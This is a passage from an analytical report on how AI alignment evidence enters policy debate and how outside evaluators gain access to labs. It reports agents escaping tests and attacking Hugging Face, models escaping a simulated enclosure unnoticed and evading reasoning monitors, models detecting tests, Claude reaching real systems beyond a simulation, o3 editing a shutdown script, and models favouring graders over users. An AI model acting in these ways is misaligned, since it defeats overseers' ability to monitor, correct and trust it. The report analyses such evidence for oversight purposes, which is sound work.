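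Some claims became broader as they spread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that labs could "no longer guarantee" that agents wouldn't swarm and escape their tests. Wijk and colleagues had examined only one company's agents over about a week. The wider claim was reasonable, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, but it didn't come from this investigation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote separately in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a warning shot and felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She made clear that she was speaking only for herself, but a reader who saw that figure in a news story could easily mistake it for a finding of the report.

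Some reassuring details got lost, as did some that would have alarmed people more. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message board. At least one that found out about the attack refused to take part. But the investigation didn't cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and could not rule out that those agents had misled them.

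Jacob Coxon's letter of resignation from Anthropic influenced Congress at least as much as any study. It had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and brought together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. Coxon had worked on training models, not on alignment. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) also reports that lawmakers called for new rules after his warning. The incidents probably helped by making such a warning believable.

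### Assessments that both sides can quote

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents were becoming harder to oversee. Companies often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved", which makes monitoring more important. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

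One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.

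The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total, so the model escaped unnoticed in at most about 16 percent of all runs. The model tested was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains this in its text but gives only the 45 percent figure in its summary. Politicians are most likely to see that figure, though it is too early to know what they will do with the report.

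The result still matters despite the refusals, because the institute was measuring what models can do when told to, and a misaligned model might not refuse. But the report contains no estimate of how often models try to evade monitors in ordinary use, so it is better evidence that safeguards are weakening than that models are resisting human control.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report are even easier to quote selectively. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk had probably been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they called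 Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only the company's internal version of the report to work from.

A second review, from November, drew on much more of Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

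Independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic twice but found its evidence inadequate, so both opponents and supporters of slowing down can accurately cite them. The reason METR gave is more important. If the risk was low because the models were weak, the finding becomes less reassuring as they get stronger. That is a good argument for preparing to slow down, but a weaker one for having stopped in July.

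### Reassuring results and suspect motives

Governments also publicise good news. When the UK AI Security Institute released its first report on AI trends in December 2025, the government announced that safeguards were improving. Testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* linked this progress to unlocking AI's "full potential", but also said that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable. The improvement was in preventing misuse, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still have goals its developers didn't intend.

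Anthropic's use of its own findings drew more criticism. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked this back. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei conceded it could have been handled better.

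The letter was partly right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a set-up mistake had connected it. The mistake explains how Claude reached real systems. Whether Claude should have noticed that they were real and stopped is a separate question about alignment. Anthropic's first search missed one of the incidents. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search's initial scan had flagged.

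Many opponents of a slowdown don't discuss the findings. Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and accused him of being alarmist before Anthropic's share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the labs might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Platformer noted that some investors who called the slowdown a ploy by the leading companies were themselves predicting AI-related power cuts and bioweapons. Better experiments won't persuade people who distrust the labs, though evidence from researchers with no stake in a lab might.

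### Problems that leaders can see

The computer scientist Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that good alignment results could do harm even if nobody misquotes them. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until someone has solved it. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the AI before it is solved.

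Dai argues that when researchers solve a legible problem, leaders deploy sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Work on highly legible problems may therefore have little value or even do harm. Making an illegible problem legible, however, is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then delay deployment. On this view, a successful alignment result can undo part of what a slowdown campaign achieves.

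In a hypothetical case, a visible problem needs 40 team-years of work and a hidden one needs 20. Eight teams work on the visible problem and two on the hidden one.

| | Leaders wait until the visible problem is solved | Leaders deploy after three years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No new teams | Deployment after 5 years, hidden problem half solved | Visible 60% solved, hidden 30% |
| Eight more teams on the visible problem | Deployment after 2.5 years, hidden problem a quarter solved | Visible fully solved, hidden 30% |
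| Eight more teams on the hidden problem | Deployment after 5 years, both solved | Visible 60% solved, hidden fully solved |

Extra work on the visible problem does harm only if leaders wait for that problem to be solved before deploying AI. Several readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

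Since then, labs have sometimes waited. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the summer's incidents. These decisions support Dai's assumption and show that alignment tests can delay a release without a campaign or law.

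Later events partly fit Dai's worry. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI reported in its system card that the new model showed more signs that it could detect when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The company had held back a model with obvious faults and then released one whose faults might be harder to detect. However, these problems were legible, since OpenAI had found and published them, and it released the model anyway, as Dai's critics would have predicted.

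Another objection is that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to learn how to tackle hidden ones, a view Dai attributes to Paul Christiano. Dai replied that some even less visible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. One reader worried less about earlier deployment than about methods such as RLHF, which they thought often make the hidden problems worse. Another distrusted any argument against doing something plainly good because other people will respond badly.

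Dai's argument is strongest for a lab that actually delays releases until its models pass its tests, and weak for one that releases on schedule regardless of the results. It also gives campaigners and researchers a reason to cooperate. If governments' conditions for resuming development covered hidden problems, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, solving the visible ones would no longer be enough.

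### Does campaigning change what researchers study?

Campaigners need findings that legislators can understand quickly, which could lead researchers to favour vivid demonstrations. Summerfield and colleagues see a risk of groupthink, noting that a small, close-knit group, most of whom are sincerely worried about AI, wrote most of the scheming papers. Palisade chooses some of its experiments partly to inform policymakers, so it has a reason to prefer striking results.

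Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and other pressures work in the opposite direction. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they depend on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Companies also like to report good scores. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on tests.

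If a group published only its alarming results, that would suggest distortion. Palisade reported which models allowed the shutdown as well as which resisted. The UK AI Security Institute has published findings that safeguards are improving and that models are becoming harder to monitor, along with its own staff's criticism of scheming research. Registering experiments in advance, as some researchers now do, would make it easier to see whether other groups are as open.

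Arguments about strategy can also change research priorities without any public campaign. After reading Dai's post, one person who had been thinking about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons decided to care slightly less about them because leaders already understood that danger.

### Theorems and demonstrations

Foundational results seem to play almost no direct part in the public debate. In the appeals described here, politicians cite incidents, a resignation and the opinions of famous scientists. None cites a theorem about shutdown or a proof that some safety method can't work. This is only an impression from prominent cases, because nobody has counted citations across a large set of speeches and bills.

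Theory influences the debate indirectly, by guiding experiments. Theorists predicted power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, and experimenters then looked for both in real models. Sanders didn't need to know this history to tell the public about agents that escaped control, so the theorists got no credit and probably no funding from it.

The problem Dai describes is worse for foundational work, since much of it deals with dangers that are hard to see. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some that he has spent years trying to explain, including the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research, and the risk that an economy run by advanced AI might concentrate power. Dai admits to some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter.

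Demonstrations can't replace foundational research, because inferring from o3's edited script that a superintelligence would refuse to be switched off requires theory. Campaigners who make this inference in public rely on that research whether or not they cite it, and opponents can fairly ask how good the theory is.

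## Whether campaigning costs outside researchers their access to labs

Three outside researchers could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI let them into its offices. A lab chooses which outsiders see its unreleased models and internal records, so it could shut someone out as punishment for campaigning against its business. How much this would hurt alignment research depends on how much of the research needs a lab's permission.

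### Levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can study | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Published papers | Most theory, such as MIRI's work on shutdown buttons |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | The model's inner workings, and how it changes with more training | Much interpretability, and trials of training methods |
| Ordinary paid use | Answers from released models | Tests of behaviour |
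| Early testing | A model shortly before release | Checks for dangerous abilities |
| Internal models and documents | Unreleased models, their written reasoning and company records | Reviews of a lab's safeguards |
| Work inside the company | Training in progress, internal tools and staff | Studies of how misbehaviour develops |

Pure theorists have no access to lose, and a lab can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. But the strongest models aren't available to download, so a campaign could hurt most the researchers who want to test whether a general method works on the best current systems.

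Early testing by outside groups is fairly well established. OpenAI has used it since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 outside groups tested skills such as deception, hacking and working alone for long periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that testers could publish freely about released models but needed its approval to publish pre-release results. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved what METR disclosed.

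Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues this still isn't enough. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), nobody could have caught the Hugging Face problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

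Some fairly general research needs inside access too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a joint finding with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over what users ask for. Researchers had to compare the same model at several stages of training to see this, and labs rarely publish the intermediate versions.

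### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the main terms. Six people from METR get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

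METR's first big study from inside Anthropic was less open than those terms suggest. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR explained in its accompanying review that Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The work started in August, before the October announcement, which may be why the narrower categories didn't apply.

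A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White, who runs its British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White (2026) refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A company that wants AI to slow down has a real reason to withhold methods that would speed up its rivals, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material describes such methods.

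### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with restricted contact with employees |
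| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they should | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

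Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if the public version is incomplete. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the scheme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for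 such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Criticism is safer than advocacy

Transluce doesn't mention advocacy in its account of its agreement with OpenAI. The clauses that METR and Apollo have made public cover confidentiality and publication, and don't address their staff's political opinions. But OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A lab could stretch "conflict of interest" to cover someone who campaigns to halt its business, though there is no sign that OpenAI has done this.

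Evaluators have asked for protection, but mainly for their findings. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Charles Foster of METR and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They want evaluators protected from retaliation by labs for their choice of methods, what they discover or unflattering conclusions. They also want funding to continue even after an unfavorable report. These protections apparently wouldn't cover an evaluator who spoke at a PauseAI rally.

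So far labs have tolerated a good deal of criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review in which Jurkovic and colleagues called its risk report far from adequate, but it let them publish without redactions. METR also published the investigation of OpenAI's agents in August, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR less than three months later. But METR is a well-known evaluator, and both labs were under public pressure to admit outsiders. Labs might be less tolerant of a graduate student with an equally harsh result.

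There is less evidence about advocacy. None of the four assessors seems to campaign for a slowdown as an organisation. The closest case is Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center ran the evaluation team that became METR. Cotra cites his personal statement as one sign that researchers now think the danger justifies slowing AI development. In September, OpenAI's foundation gave him a seat on its board, a far more powerful position than an assessor's. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, suggests that the appointment was partly for show. A deal with California's attorney general also required OpenAI to add a director to the foundation's board, so the appointment doesn't prove that the company welcomes people with such views.

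According to White's letter, Dario Amodei now wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which makes it harder for Anthropic, at least, to exclude people for wanting a slowdown. More than a thousand lab employees have also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and none is known to have lost access. Demanding a permanent ban is different, because no lab has endorsed one and no embedded assessor is known to have demanded one.

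There is no well-known case of a lab refusing, withdrawing or threatening a researcher's access because of slowdown advocacy. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because labs seldom announce whom they turn away and can give other reasons for a refusal, such as security or lack of staff time.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The clearest case of a lab pressuring outside critics involved legal demands for documents, not access to models. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit in which Elon Musk sought to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company, and it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

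Nathan Calvin, then Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. OpenAI sought his private messages about a California AI safety bill and material about Musk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston later had trouble buying insurance for the group and blamed the subpoena.

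OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were secretly funding its critics. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk wasn't funding them. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career.

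Kwon's explanation could account for questions about Musk and money, but it is a poor reason to demand messages about a state safety bill. Even if OpenAI didn't intend to intimidate anyone, a two-person nonprofit that receives such a demand may have to hire a lawyer, and others will notice. The subpoenaed groups were mostly campaigners and watchdogs rather than alignment researchers seeking access, but a researcher deciding whether to sign the groups' next letter could still reasonably take the subpoenas as a warning.

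### The proposed safe harbour

Researchers who use only public accounts face a smaller version of the same risk. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they usually have to ask it to, which breaks the company's usage rules. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost several Midjourney accounts after showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from famous films.

In March 2024 Southen co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* with Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They argued that fear of losing an account or being sued was already discouraging research, and they asked AI companies for a legal and a technical promise. The legal promise was not to sue anyone who tested a company's models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical promise was not to suspend such people's accounts, and to let an independent body such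 as a university decide who qualified. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

No general safe harbour followed. Several companies protect people who report security flaws, but these protections often exclude research on how a model behaves. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety testers from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought companies' terms of use were the main obstacle. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a template safe-harbour promise that companies could adopt. In September 2026 the signatories of *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* were still asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

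The proposal would help researchers whose findings embarrass a company, but it wouldn't require a lab to show anyone an unreleased model or invite campaigners inside.

### When campaigners won access for others

The best example of pressure leading to more access comes from PauseAI's British chapter. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to publish safety information about their models and explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in testing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short safety document, which didn't name any outside testers.

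The chapter protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices that June, and in August it published the open letter that 60 policymakers signed. The signatories asked Google to publish its safety reports on a fixed schedule and name the governments and independent groups that tested each model. Google said it was keeping its promises. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November, it said that Britain's AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo Research and others had assessed the model independently.

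If the letter helped, which the dates alone can't show, the campaigners risked annoying Google while the institute and Apollo benefited without having to sign anything. This is close to the threat version of the radical flank effect.

Plans for a slowdown may also create a lasting need for outside researchers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei calling embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". If labs promise each other to slow down, somebody has to check that they do. Evaluators can already count chips and read training logs, but they need better alignment research before they can verify that a model is safe. Cotra worries that the labs are getting ahead of the science, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. A slowdown that had to be verified would therefore make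 both lab access and alignment research more valuable.

### Why PauseAI US stays out

PauseAI US refuses to work with the labs because it fears industry capture, in which a company gradually gains influence over the people who are supposed to check it.

Gyges makes a similar case against METR, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Commercial interests can also matter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but Mowshowitz thinks its new role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

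METR has worried about giving labs credibility they don't deserve. One of its staff wrote that METR wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw every lab and would raise the alarm if anything went badly wrong. The same person thought METR's work was limited more by the labs' willingness to share information than by a lack of staff or expertise.

The reply to PauseAI US is that people who stay away from the labs know less. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before came from internal data and interviews that no protester could have obtained. NPR reports that the estimate prompted calls for new regulation, and it also led to the questions from the House of Commons committee. During PauseAI US's April conference, a congressional staffer asked one delegation about the group's dealings with the labs. The official answer was that it had none.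 A MIRI employee in the delegation then took over, drawing on conversations the employee had had or heard elsewhere.

PauseAI US can keep its policy because other people go inside the labs and publish what they find. It needs enough general knowledge of AI to persuade a member of Congress, and it can quote METR for the rest. If every group worried about AI followed the same policy, campaigners would have to rely on leaks, resignations and the labs' own announcements. But nobody could safely complain about redactions if every group depended on the labs' goodwill.

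### What researchers keep to themselves

Researchers can be deterred from campaigning by guessing what a lab would dislike, even if the lab never threatens them. A researcher who hopes to work with OpenAI next year may decline to sign a petition, and neither the petition's organisers nor OpenAI will know why. The best evidence of this caution comes from the three investigators of OpenAI's agents, who let the prospect of future invitations influence some of their drafting. Researchers are probably more tempted to stay quiet about policy, since they can usually do so without leaving anything out of a paper.

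Fear among lab employees can also limit what outside researchers learn. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show why companies shouldn't supervise themselves. Whatever the merits of those cases, an employee who fears for their job will probably share less with an embedded assessor, especially if the assessor has to tell OpenAI about the conversation.

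Some evaluators also have reasons unrelated to labs for avoiding campaigns. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism. An evaluator that wants both political parties to trust its results might refuse to endorse a pause even if no lab objected. Some researchers don't support a pause at all. So not every evaluator that stays silent does so out of fear of the labs.
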